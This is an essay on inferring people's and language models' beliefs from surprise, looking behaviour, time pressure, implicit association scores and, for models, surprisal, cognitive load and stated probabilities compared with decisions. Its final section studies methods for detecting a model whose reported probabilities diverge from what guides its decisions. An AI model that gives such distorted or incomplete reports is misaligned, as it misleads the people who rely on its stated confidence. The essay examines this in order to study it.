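Juliet's surprise at the two excellent essays differs by 3.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which means she thought one essay ten times as likely as the other. Nobody can measure her surprise in bits by watching her face, but an investigator may need only to know which essay surprised her more. If two essays are equally good but one surprises her more, and nothing else about them could explain the difference, she thought that one was less likely.

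The ordinary essays help to exclude other explanations. Juliet might read her black students' essays with special attention, or feel anxious about grading them fairly. Either would strengthen her reactions to their essays whatever the quality. But if she expects less of these students, their excellent essays should surprise her more than a white student's would, and their ordinary essays should surprise her less. This design doesn't exclude every emotional explanation. If she felt especially relieved whenever a black student did well, she might react just as strongly to the excellent essays without having thought them unlikely.

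Even an unambiguous result would show only what Juliet expected of some essays. A teacher who thinks the races equally intelligent might expect weaker work from students whose schools taught them less about writing essays, and in a real class she might be right. Schwitzgebel could stipulate that Juliet's students do equally well, but an investigator would have to check. The investigator would also need further evidence to infer a belief about intelligence from an expectation about essays.

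Surprise can also help separate beliefs from aliefs. The visitor who trembles on the glass walkway is presumably not surprised to reach the other side, which fits Gendler's view that she believed it was safe. Albahari thinks Fiona, the phobic visitor, also believes the walkway is unsafe. If so, Fiona should be at least somewhat surprised when it holds. If she were only relieved, that would count against Albahari's account.

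### Children who look one way and answer another

Wendy Clements and Josef Perner reported in 1994 that where young children look can conflict with what they say. They used a version of a standard test in which a character leaves an object in one place and someone moves it while he is away. When asked where the character will look for it, most children under four name the object's new location, as if he must know what they know. Clements and Perner also watched the children's eyes while they waited for him to come back. Many three-year-olds looked first at the old location, where he should go given what he had seen, and then gave the wrong answer aloud.

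Looking ahead and surprise are both evidence of what a person expects, because she looks to where she expects something to happen and is surprised if it happens elsewhere. These children may have understood that the character had a false belief before they could say so. But they may only have grasped that he didn't know where the object was because he hadn't seen where it went, which a child could work out without any idea of where he believed it was.

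In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities with 81 children aged about three or four. A hungry toy bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box, and the children had to catch her with a sieve as she came down. An experimenter put food in one box, and a second puppet moved it to the other. The bear saw both events, only the first, or neither. If she saw only the first, she had a false belief about where the food was. If she saw neither, she had no belief about it for the children to track.

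When the bear had seen everything, 77 per cent of the children looked first at the box with the food, compared with 43 per cent when she had a false belief and 51 per cent when she was ignorant. The last two figures did not differ reliably from each other or from chance. So the children did not confidently expect a misinformed bear to go to the food, but there was no good evidence that they expected her to go to the empty box. Where they looked was also largely unrelated to how they answered the standard spoken question. This makes it less likely that the two tests measure a single ability that shows in where children look before they can put it into words.

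Other studies removed the spoken question, and many of them have failed to replicate. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), whose team included two of the original researchers, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Only about half correctly anticipated what a person would do even when her beliefs made no difference, and those children failed to do so when she had a false belief. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of this general kind, 36 of which measured anticipatory looking, and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications.

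ManyBabies 2, an international project by researchers on both sides of the dispute, therefore began with the simpler distinction between knowing and not knowing. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the project's full results, which cover 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In the test, the mouse came out, hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the move or was behind a door and saw neither hiding place. The bear then went into the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds while an eye-tracker or webcam recorded which exit the viewer looked at.

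Adults did what the researchers predicted. Of the time they spent looking at the two exits, they spent about 58 per cent on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 38 per cent when it didn't. Toddlers looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear didn't know where the mouse was (about 66 per cent) than when it did (about 56 per cent).

One possible explanation is that toddlers followed the mouse and lost track of the bear. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults shifted their gaze between the two animals almost twice as often as toddlers did. When the bear had missed the move, slightly more time had also passed since the mouse was in its first hiding place, which may have made that place easier to forget. The result is therefore evidence against relying on toddlers' anticipatory looks to measure whether they can tell knowledge from ignorance, but it doesn't establish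 that they can't. The project has not yet tested false beliefs, and it measured where viewers looked before an outcome rather than how they reacted to one.

Schwitzgebel thinks developmental psychologists are too quick to assume that when methods disagree about the age at which children understand something, one of them must be faulty. Researchers dismiss the hard tests if they think understanding comes early, and the easy tests if they think it comes late. If believing something means having many separate tendencies, a child may acquire some of them months or years before others, and good methods should disagree in the meantime. This reasonably describes a child who reliably looks to the right place and gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't help with looking results that other laboratories can't reproduce.

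### Infants' reactions to unexpected events

Violation-of-expectation studies measure a reaction after the outcome. The experimenter shows an infant two events that are as alike as possible, one of which should be unexpected, and times how long the infant looks at each. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this method to test whether 15-month-olds understand false beliefs.

In an experiment described by Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), a woman hid a toy in a green box. For some infants, the toy moved to a yellow box while she was away, so she should have thought it was still in the green one. For others, it moved to the yellow box while she watched and returned to the green box after she left, so she should have thought it was in the yellow one. She then came back and reached into one of the boxes. In both cases, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the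 toy was.

An investigator would want the same crossover from Juliet. Infants looked longer at a reach into the yellow box in one condition and at a reach into the green box in the other, so a liking for one colour can't explain both results. Nor can a preference for unfamiliar movements, because all the infants had already seen the woman reach into the green box. More elaborate explanations based on novelty remain possible, since the two conditions also left infants with different memories of how the toy and the woman had moved. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether a person knows something. An infant who expected an ignorant person to get it wrong would look longer when that person got it right, without having any idea of what the person believed. Barone and colleagues describe the results of attempts to reproduce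 such findings with modified designs as mixed but mostly negative.

The evidence is better for expectations about physical objects. Infants look longer when a ball appears to pass through a wall, but this may be because the sight is new to them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) pooled 76 studies of infants' reasoning about objects and people, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, and measured the effects of unexpectedness and visual novelty in the same data. Each independently affected how long infants looked, so novelty alone doesn't explain the results. Infants' later behavior also suggests that they do more than stare idly. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which infants who had seen an unexpected sample of objects come out of a box later spent more time touching the box and reaching inside. Infants might explore a box because it had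 drawn their attention, but their interest in that particular box suggests that they connected it with the unexpected sample.

Some infant findings have received less support from studies with larger samples or different measures. The *ManyBabies 3* project tested whether 839 infants in 30 laboratories could learn a pattern in a series of syllables, and found no significant difference in looking time between sequences that followed the pattern and sequences that broke it. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) measured pupil size in infants of 9 to 10 months and found no clear response to unexpected events across different kinds of event. Pupils also widen in dim light and with mental effort, so pupil size may be a poor substitute for looking time.

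These failures are hard to interpret. An infant who looks equally long at two events may have had no expectation, may have had one that the experiment didn't engage, or may have been surprised without showing it. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, defend the method and describe many newer measures that researchers now use alongside total looking time. If several measures agreed, a positive result would be more convincing and a failure would be harder to explain away.

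### Surprise and beliefs about one's own beliefs

Davidson would have denied that these infants were surprised. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. He argues that to be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. Noticing this means believing that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson also held that only creatures with language can have the concept of belief, so on his view infants and animals could be startled but not surprised.

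The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He argues that surprise requires only a conflict between what a creature expects and what it perceives, and that a mind can respond to this conflict without representing either side as a belief. This is plausible for many everyday cases. If a woman picks up an empty milk carton that she thinks is full, her arm flies up before she has time to think about her beliefs.

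Davidson could answer that the arm shows only a failed preparation, and reserve the word "surprise" for something richer. That would barely affect the inference from outward signs, because an infant who looks longer at one of two matched events must still have distinguished them somehow. The distinction matters more for deciding whether the infant's earlier state was a belief. A muscle can be ready for a heavy carton much as a visitor's legs are ready to step back from a drop, and Gendler would call the visitor's state an alief.

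Juliet has the concept of belief, so she meets Davidson's condition. She can notice that a student's essay surprised her and ask what she must have been expecting, so she may learn about her bias the same way an observer would.

### Surprisal in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate surprisal exactly. For a token t that follows some context c,

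S(t | c) = −log P(t | c).

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes using surprisal to study what models represent without asking them to write an answer. For example, "Paris" should have lower surprisal than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is". Katz extends the method to rating scales by measuring the surprisal of each number from 1 to 5 and taking the number with the lowest surprisal as the model's preferred answer. If several numbers have similar surprisal, the model is uncertain.

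Low surprisal doesn't mean the model treats a statement as true. Katz acknowledges that "Paris" may be likely only because it often ends such sentences in the training text. Common falsehoods can be likely for the same reason. If many people write that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, the word "brains" will have low surprisal at the end of that sentence, even in a model that calls the claim a myth when asked about it.

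The comparison can also be distorted when an answer has more than one spelling. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of two spellings of the right answer and 0.4 to the only spelling of a wrong one. Each correct spelling has a surprisal of 1.74 bits and the wrong answer has 1.32, so the wrong answer looks more expected. But the right answer has a total probability of 0.6, and so a surprisal of only 0.74 bits.

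Juliet's startled look is useful evidence because it comes from a different process than her speeches about equality. A language model, however, produces its answers from the same probabilities we use to calculate surprisal, so the surprisal of its answer to a direct question mostly measures how likely the model is to give that answer. An investigator could get evidence that is more independent of what the model says when asked by measuring surprisal in text that isn't an answer. For instance, she could give the model a teacher's report on an essay, change only the student's name, and compare the surprisal of the word "excellent". This has the same structure as the test for Juliet. But a difference might reflect how people write about students with those names rather than anything the model would rely on in grading an essay.

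Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, compared surprisal with what models report when asked how much they expected a word. They used sentences in which Mary digs a hole with a shovel or a fork. People normally find the shovel version easier to read, but if they have just read that Mary is a surprising person, they tend to finish the fork version faster. Surprisal did not reproduce this reversal in any of the nine models tested. Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more likely than calling her boring did, but "fork" was still less likely than "shovel".

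Much as with the coin tosses, a single word can have a high surprisal even when the model strongly expected that kind of word. Suppose a model gives "shovel" a probability of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 equally among ninety unusual tools, including "fork". The surprisal of "fork" is then 6.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for "shovel". But the model's probability that the word is one of the unusual tools is 0.9, so that outcome has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits.

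Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to think about each word and rate from 0 to 100 how much they expected it. The reversal now appeared in three of the four kinds of context tested. They conclude that models' sensitivity to such cues comes from reasoning about the sentence afterwards and is absent from their next-word predictions.

The experiment gives good evidence that the surprisal of a single word is a poor guide to what people find natural, but weaker evidence that a model's reports and its predictions disagree. For the reported ratings, the experiment measured how far a word's rating moved when the cue was added. If the rating for "fork" rose from 10 to 40 and the rating for "shovel" fell from 95 to 70, that would count as a reversal, even though the model still rated "shovel" higher. Surprisal moved in the same directions in the sentences about Mary, where "fork"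 became more likely and "shovel" less likely.

Models can also arrive at similar surprisal through different internal processing. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested three small, older models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on more than 3,000 unfinished sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar final probabilities (a correlation of 0.92). To see how each model reached them, they converted the activity in its earlier layers into guesses at the next word. The words that people would choose became more likely gradually across Pythia's layers, while much of the change in GPT-2 came at the very end. For one sentence about Easter Island, an early layer of Pythia produced strings of brackets, while an early layer of GPT-2 produced common words such as "the".

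The different routes matter mainly to representationalists, who can't infer from equal surprisal that two models have stored the same thing. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that surprisal varies between models and between layers of one model, and that modest changes in the wording of the context can alter it substantially. An investigator who compares the surprisal of "excellent" after two students' names would therefore need to repeat the comparison in many differently worded reports before treating the difference as evidence that the model expects different things of the students.

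## Responses under time pressure and cognitive load

Juliet's generous reading of her black students' comments takes effort, so her grades might follow her first impressions more closely if she had sixty essays to grade before morning. Psychologists use the same idea to study responses that people usually keep in check. They give some participants a strict time limit or a second task, let others answer at leisure, and compare the answers.

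Suppose that a person's quick response to a question is wrong with probability q, and that she corrects a wrong response with probability c. Her chance of answering wrongly is then

(1 − c)q.

If q is 0.5 and c is 0.6, she makes errors 20 per cent of the time. If time pressure lowers c to 0.3, her error rate rises to 35 per cent, and the extra errors are responses she would normally have corrected.

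But she would also reach 35 per cent if she had no time to read half the questions and guessed at those. Control questions, on which her quick response is usually right, can separate the two explanations. If she gets only 5 per cent of these wrong without time pressure, guessing at half of them would raise her error rate to 27.5 per cent, while the weaker correction would raise it only to about 9 per cent.

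This reasoning assumes that the quick response takes less effort than the correction, which isn't always true. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, point out that social norms mostly guide people automatically, even when they are distracted. If Juliet's courtesy towards black students were automatic, distracting her would not disrupt it and so would expose nothing. The reasoning also assumes that pressure doesn't create the response it seems to expose. A hurried person may be anxious, or may care more about finishing than about being right, and so give an answer she would never have been inclined to give at leisure.

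### Seeing purposes in nature

In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston used time pressure to test whether scientists keep a childhood tendency to see purposes in nature. They asked chemists, geologists and physicists at leading American universities whether explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" were true. Trees do produce oxygen that animals breathe, but that isn't why they produce it. According to Boston University, where Kelemen works, some of the scientists had to answer quickly and others had as long as they liked. Undergraduates, and local college graduates of about the scientists' age, did the same task.

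The task had 100 sentences. Thirty gave unwarranted purposes for natural things, and the other 70 were controls. Some controls gave true or false causes, such as that soda fizzes because it releases carbon dioxide. Others gave purposes for human actions and artefacts, such as that women put on perfume to smell pleasant.

Under time pressure, the scientists accepted more unwarranted claims about purpose but stayed accurate on the control sentences. They accepted fewer of these claims overall than the undergraduates and the local graduates. In a second study, English and history professors did no worse than the scientists. The British Psychological Society took this to mean that advanced education of any kind helps to partly mask a belief in purposes. It could also mean that professors of any subject read sentences carefully, which would lower their error rate whether or not they had a belief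 to mask.

Western participants might have picked up the tendency to accept unwarranted purposes from centuries of talk about a creator. *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, by Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, reports a test of this possibility with 105 students in Beijing, whose average belief in gods was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hurried students had at most 5.3 seconds for each sentence, just enough to read it and respond. Time pressure raised their errors by 14 percentage points on the unwarranted purposes and by 6 points on the controls. If pressure affected both kinds of sentence equally, a gap this large between the two increases would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The team also mentions successful experiments in the United States and Ireland, and an unpublished one of its own that failed.

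The average error rate across the controls can hide a general inclination to say "true", because that inclination would raise errors on the false controls and lower them on the true ones. But hurried people don't accept every claim about purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, note that adults in earlier experiments quickly rejected claims such as "animals grow ears because they need to smell things".

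Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge explanations that cite a purpose partly by how well a thing suits its supposed function. The claim that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe sounds right because oxygen is what animals need. Good fit is a useful clue, since wings suit flying because they evolved for it, but it can mislead, since noses also suit holding up glasses. In one of their experiments, people accepted more unwarranted explanations of this kind when the fit was good, whether or not they were in a hurry. A hurried chemist who accepts the claim about trees may therefore be relying on a shortcut for judging explanations, without any standing belief that trees serve animals.

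### Atheists with less than a second to answer

In *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) tested whether non-religious people tend to see nature as purposefully made. Participants looked at photographs of natural things, such as giraffes, mountains and hurricanes, and pressed a key to say whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Some had only 865 milliseconds to respond, the average response time in a pilot study. As a control, other participants saw the same photographs and judged whether a human had made each thing.

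The table shows how often non-religious participants said yes, in per cent.

| Participants | Some being, unhurried | Some being, hurried | A human, unhurried | A human, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Americans recruited online | 22 | 38 | 7 | 9 |
| Members of North American atheist groups | 3 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Finns | 12 | 22 | 3 | 8 |

Time pressure increased "yes" answers about some being by 10 to 16 points, but increased those about humans by only 2 to 5. The photographs, keys and deadline were the same in both cases, so people weren't simply pressing "yes" more often when hurried.

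Participants may have found the question about "any being" harder than the one about humans, though. People can easily see that a human didn't make a mountain, but "any being" is an odd phrase to interpret in under a second. The experiment also included cartoon characters such as Eeyore, for which the right answer was yes because somebody drew them. Among the atheists, time pressure raised wrong answers about the cartoons by 14 points, about as much as it raised "yes" answers about nature. Järnefelt and colleagues think the cartoon errors came partly from people trying to avoid saying yes, which would make their "yes" answers about nature more striking. But we would also expect errors in both directions if people in a hurry struggled with any picture that needed more thought.

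Some participants who denied that gods exist nevertheless agreed that the Earth is alive or that nature is a powerful being, so their hurried answers may not have conflicted much with what they professed. Järnefelt and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who rejected these ideas too, and concluded from the three samples together that hurry still had an effect, but the samples differed. Among the Finns who rejected these ideas, "yes" answers rose under time pressure from 3 to 17 per cent when the question was about a maker of any kind, and from 3 to 6 per cent when it was about a human maker. Among the members of atheist groups who rejected them, "yes" answers to both questions rose from 1 to 5 per cent. The numbers of people are small, but these atheists showed no special tendency to see a non-human maker.

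### Facts that conflict with intuition

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to people's childhood theories of nature when they learn scientific ones. Scientific American reported on a study they published the following year, in which 150 college students judged 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, genetics and other subjects. Science and intuition agreed on half the statements and conflicted on the rest. The students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. For example, they took longer to confirm that the earth orbits the sun than that the moon orbits the earth. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young note that "bubbles have weight" is harder to verify than "bricks have weight".

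Response times provide information that error rates don't, because a student who answers correctly after a delay may have had to overcome a wrong answer first. Some delays may instead be due to unfamiliarity. People seldom read about the weight of bubbles, so a sentence about it may take longer to process. But unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain why students are slow to confirm that the earth orbits the sun, which they have heard since primary school.

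Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge masks people's first intuitions rather than replacing them. In support, *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites brain-imaging studies in which areas involved in inhibition were more active when people reasoned about counterintuitive science. However, those areas are active in many demanding tasks. The Beijing experiment also included the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the different colour it names. Students who did well on this task were no less likely to accept unwarranted purpose-based explanations. If those errors came mainly from failing to suppress a first response, these students should have made fewer of them.

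### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test also relies on fast responses, but it doesn't ask people to judge whether anything is true. In its best-known version, a person sorts faces and words with two keys. In one round she presses the left key for white faces and pleasant words, and the right key for black faces and unpleasant words. In another round the faces swap keys. Suppose she takes 700 milliseconds on average in the first round and 800 in the other. Her score is the difference divided by the standard deviation of her response times. If the standard deviation is 250 milliseconds, she scores 0.4, which indicates that she associates unpleasant words more readily with black faces than with white faces.

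The score doesn't show why she makes the association. She may dislike black people, or she may know that many others do. Or she may have spent the week reading about racial violence, and black faces may now bring unpleasant things to mind because she sympathises with the victims.

People's scores also change considerably between sittings. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald, who helped create the test, and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between sittings at about 0.5.

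Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that scores on the Implicit Association Test predict behaviour weakly. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.27 across topics ranging from race to consumer choices. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination. They found a correlation of about 0.15 for race, and the test predicted behaviour no better than asking people about their attitudes. In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues pooled 217 research reports on behaviour between social groups and found a correlation of about 0.10.

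A correlation of 0.15 means that the scores account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The test's instability explains some of this weakness, but not much. If two sittings correlate at 0.5, and the studies measured behaviour perfectly, the correlation without the instability would be

0.15/√0.5 ≈ 0.21.

Juliet's students could therefore learn little from her score about how she is likely to grade them. The average score of a large group is more stable, because random changes in individual scores tend to cancel out. Even so, when Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled nearly 500 experiments in 2019, they found little evidence that changing people's scores on tests of this kind changed their behavior.

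### Belief, association or misreading

A physicist in a hurry might agree that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. She may have believed this since childhood, and her training may only have taught her to deny it. Or she may not believe it, but the sentence feels right because she associates trees with oxygen and oxygen with breathing. Her response would then be closer to what Gendler calls an alief. She may also have read "so that" as "with the result that", in which case she was correctly describing an effect of trees producing oxygen, not a purpose.

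An investigator could test for misreading with a sentence that is true if "so that" means "with the result that" but absurd if it states a purpose, such as "People sweat so that their shirts get damp". A physicist who misreads "so that" should accept this sentence too, while one who rejects it under the same deadline has understood that it is about purposes. The control sentences in the Beijing experiment took as long to read as the test sentences, but they may not have been as easy to misunderstand.

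Distinguishing a belief from an association is harder. Beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce new conclusions, so the investigator could ask whether trees would still produce oxygen if there were no animals. The physicist has some reason to say no if she thinks that trees produce it for the animals' sake, but not if she only associates the ideas. But a deadline short enough to prevent her from correcting herself may also prevent her from drawing the conclusion, and then her failure to draw it would prove nothing. The experiments on purposes and makers recorded judgments of separate sentences and pictures, so they provide little evidence either way.

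Even if we knew exactly what produced the hurried answer, we couldn't tell from that alone what the physicist believes. An accountant who has learned that a tax rate has changed might still use the old rate when a client rushes her. When she has time, she uses the new rate, would bet on it, and corrects her mistake as soon as she notices it. The old rate still comes to mind first, but few people would say she really believes it is in force. Correcting a first impression is one way people use their beliefs, so an experiment that prevents correction also prevents some of the behaviour that shows what they believe.

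Juliet differs from the accountant because her hurried grades would fit much of what she does when she has time, including her surprise at good essays and her demands when she serves on a hiring committee. Schwitzgebel can count responses under pressure as part of anyone's dispositional profile, with their importance depending on how much of the person's life they affect. They would therefore matter more for the many teachers who grade in a hurry than for physicists, who rarely have to judge the purpose of trees in a few seconds.

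Leibo and colleagues model people as completing patterns learned from experience, much as a language model does, rather than as having a slow, deliberate system that restrains a fast, intuitive one. Long practice shapes automatic responses, while explicit rules affect behavior when the person has them in mind. On this account, a hurried atheist may say yes to a question about creation because she has heard so much talk of it. Her answer would then be evidence of what is familiar to her, and there would be no reason to regard it as more sincere than her considered denial.

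### Loading a language model

Researchers can put a language model under load by giving it a second task, cluttering its instructions, or limiting the reasoning it writes before answering. They can't hurry it in quite the way they can hurry a person, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however long they are willing to wait.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted the digits and plus signs of sums between the words of sentences. For example, a model read "The cocktail blended the bartender" in this form, solved the sums, and then answered whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. Under load, people tend to rely on what usually happens and say yes. The models also answered questions about the plain sentences, and about the mixed ones when told to ignore the sums.

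Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, leaned more towards the plausible reading when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The shift was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered nearly every question correctly. The other four generally did about as badly on the implausible sentences whether or not they had to solve the sums, which suggests that the mere presence of the sums confused them. The three models that shifted were still doing the arithmetic. GPT-4o solved 99 per cent of the simplest sums, and the analysis left out every trial with a wrong sum.

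The conditions differed in more than load, though. When the models had to do the sums, the instructions told them to prioritize the sums and write out the results before answering the question. They may have neglected the sentence because they were following instructions, or because more text separated it from the answer. Emura and Sugawara also ran the task with people. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points without sums to 6.4 points with them, but only 14 people remained in the analysis, too few for a statistical test. The models' errors also don't reveal a belief that they otherwise deny, since a model that falls back on the idea that bartenders blend cocktails would affirm it if asked.

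Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, separate the difficulty of a problem from the load added by how it is presented. They gave five open models the same problems in more and less awkward forms. When they shuffled together the steps of several mathematical word problems, average accuracy fell from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent. Having to remember three words while solving problems did not affect accuracy on the mathematics, but lowered it on analogies from 45.0 to 38.5 per cent. A task that strains a person's memory may therefore have little effect on a model.

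These results show that load makes models fail, but not that it reveals what they believe. To show that, an investigator would have to predict which wrong answer the model would give and find that it became more common than other wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues offer a possible way to check whether a model is under load. They trained a small program to score load from the model's internal activity before it answers. The score distinguished shuffled problems from ordered ones almost perfectly and barely changed when the problems became harder. However, it may be detecting the layout of the text rather than load on the model.

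If written reasoning works like deliberate control, models should show less bias the more they reason. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models with 30 decision problems covering six biases. Each problem came in two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, one version might mention an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. Kraishan measured bias as how far a model's average answer moved between the versions, as a share of the answer scale. Some models ran with no reasoning, and those that could reason ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

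No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. Irrelevant numbers pulled the answers by 16 per cent of the scale on average, and the effect was as strong after the longest reasoning as after none. Presenting the same choice as a gain or as a loss shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's, so the models don't simply share human first impressions.

The limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest in 79 per cent of its attempts. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the limits and reasoned more as they rose, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest. The experiment also had only five problems for each bias, so it could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning. Kraishan's results count against assuming that a model's quick answer is biased and that reasoning would correct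 it, though they don't rule out that reasoning sometimes reduces bias. Other researchers have given extra reasoning to models trained on falsehoods, so that they know in advance which answer came from the training.

Limiting a model's reasoning text is more like hurrying a person than loading her memory. It removes steps in which the model could have worked something out, but the model can still draw on every word of the question, whereas a person repeating a long number to herself may lose track of what she was asked. A model can also do some of the work internally as it processes the question, so an answer without written reasoning may still have been corrected.

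A person like Juliet learns to correct her biased reactions but still has them, whereas training can change a model's first answer directly. If a developer trains a model to affirm that the races are equally intelligent, this may be the answer it gives most readily, in which case making it answer without reasoning would not reveal a bias. An investigator who suspected the model of Juliet's bias would learn more by having it grade essays.

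## Language models' stated probabilities compared with their decisions

An investigator can have a language model grade essays, ask it how likely each student is to deserve a distinction, and compare those probabilities with the grades. But a model will produce a number whenever asked, and it may arrive at that number through a process that has little to do with how it grades. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that training may also teach a model to report distorted probabilities, for example if the people who rated its answers preferred modest ones. Even if a model's reported probabilities match the facts over many cases, they might not affect its decisions.

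### Why methods for people transfer poorly

Paying people for accurate reports works because almost everyone would rather have more money. As Yamin and colleagues point out, nobody can credibly pay a language model, and an investigator has little reason to assume that it wants any particular thing. She can write a payment rule into the prompt, but the model may treat it as just more text. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica's satirical dialogue on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, a speaker concedes that models might not react to such a rule, because they don't experience rewards as people do.

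Yamin and colleagues told models that their reports would be scored by a squared-error rule, which rewards honest probabilities. The reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the same question was simply repeated. Those from Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed considerably more. Neither result is good evidence that the incentive had an effect, since the GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reports may have been honest already, and the Llama 4 Scout reports may have changed because of the wording.

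In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and in one condition they also bet a fictional currency on each prediction. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent with bets and 79.1 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small pilot. But the models were right on 74 per cent of bets of up to 1,000 coins and on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more, so the size of a bet served as a measure of confidence. It is less clear that betting worked as an incentive, because the comparison group gave only yes-or-no predictions and had no way to express confidence.

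Models have one advantage over people as experimental subjects. Asking a person for her beliefs can change how she then acts, as it did in the matching pennies games. A model can report a probability in one conversation and make the decision in another, with no memory of the first, and the investigator can repeat both as often as she likes.

### Testing a report against a decision

In the method that Yamin and colleagues propose, a model reads a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with an abnormal heart tracing, and reports the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or declines to decide. The investigators know whether the patient has the disease, but the model does not. They then test whether the reported probability is sufficient and whether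 it guides the decision.

A report is sufficient if the decision reveals nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose, to simplify, that the model can only treat or not treat, and consider all the patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of being ill. It treats 40 per cent of them. Of those it treats, 45 per cent are ill, and of those it doesn't treat, 20 per cent are. The overall share who are ill is

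0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30.

The model's reported probabilities are therefore perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. Yet the model picks out the sicker patients for treatment, so its decisions must depend on something, perhaps the heart tracing, that the reported probabilities don't fully reflect.

An observer who knows only the report should predict 0.30 for every patient, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she also knows the decision, she can predict 0.45 for treated patients and 0.20 for untreated patients. The decision gives her information that the report omits, and this lowers her error to 0.195, a reduction of about 7 per cent.

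The model's preferences can't easily explain this gap. A strong preference for avoiding missed illnesses would lead it to treat more patients, but if it really gave all of these patients the same 30 per cent chance of being ill, it would have no reason to treat the ill ones more often than the healthy ones. Random errors wouldn't favour the ill ones either. The test therefore needs no assumption about how much the model values each outcome.

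To make this precise, Yamin and colleagues define a "perturbed utility maximizer", an agent that tends towards actions with higher expected utility but doesn't always take the best one. It sets the probability q of taking each action so as to maximise

(the sum of q × expected utility over all actions) − C,

where C is a penalty that depends on those probabilities. One version of C makes it costly to depart from a default way of behaving. Another produces the same random errors as the food-truck model. Since the definition leaves both the utilities and the penalty open, a model that fails the sufficiency test can't be any agent of this kind that believes what it reports.

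The definition requires that utility depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise an observer could explain every decision by saying that the model likes treating patients who fit that exact description, just as one could explain everything Ingrid does by saying that she wants to do it. But this restriction can make an honest model seem to have left something out. Suppose a model wrongly ignores age when it estimates risk, but is more willing to treat older patients because it thinks delay is worse for them. If older patients are ill more often, its decisions will contain information about illness that its honest report lacks. Yamin and colleagues accept that an observer can't tell such a preference from a belief by looking at behaviour, and they choose to count it as a belief.

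Passing the sufficiency test proves little by itself. A model would pass if it reported random numbers and treated patients at random, or if it treated everybody, because its decisions would then carry no information about anyone's health.

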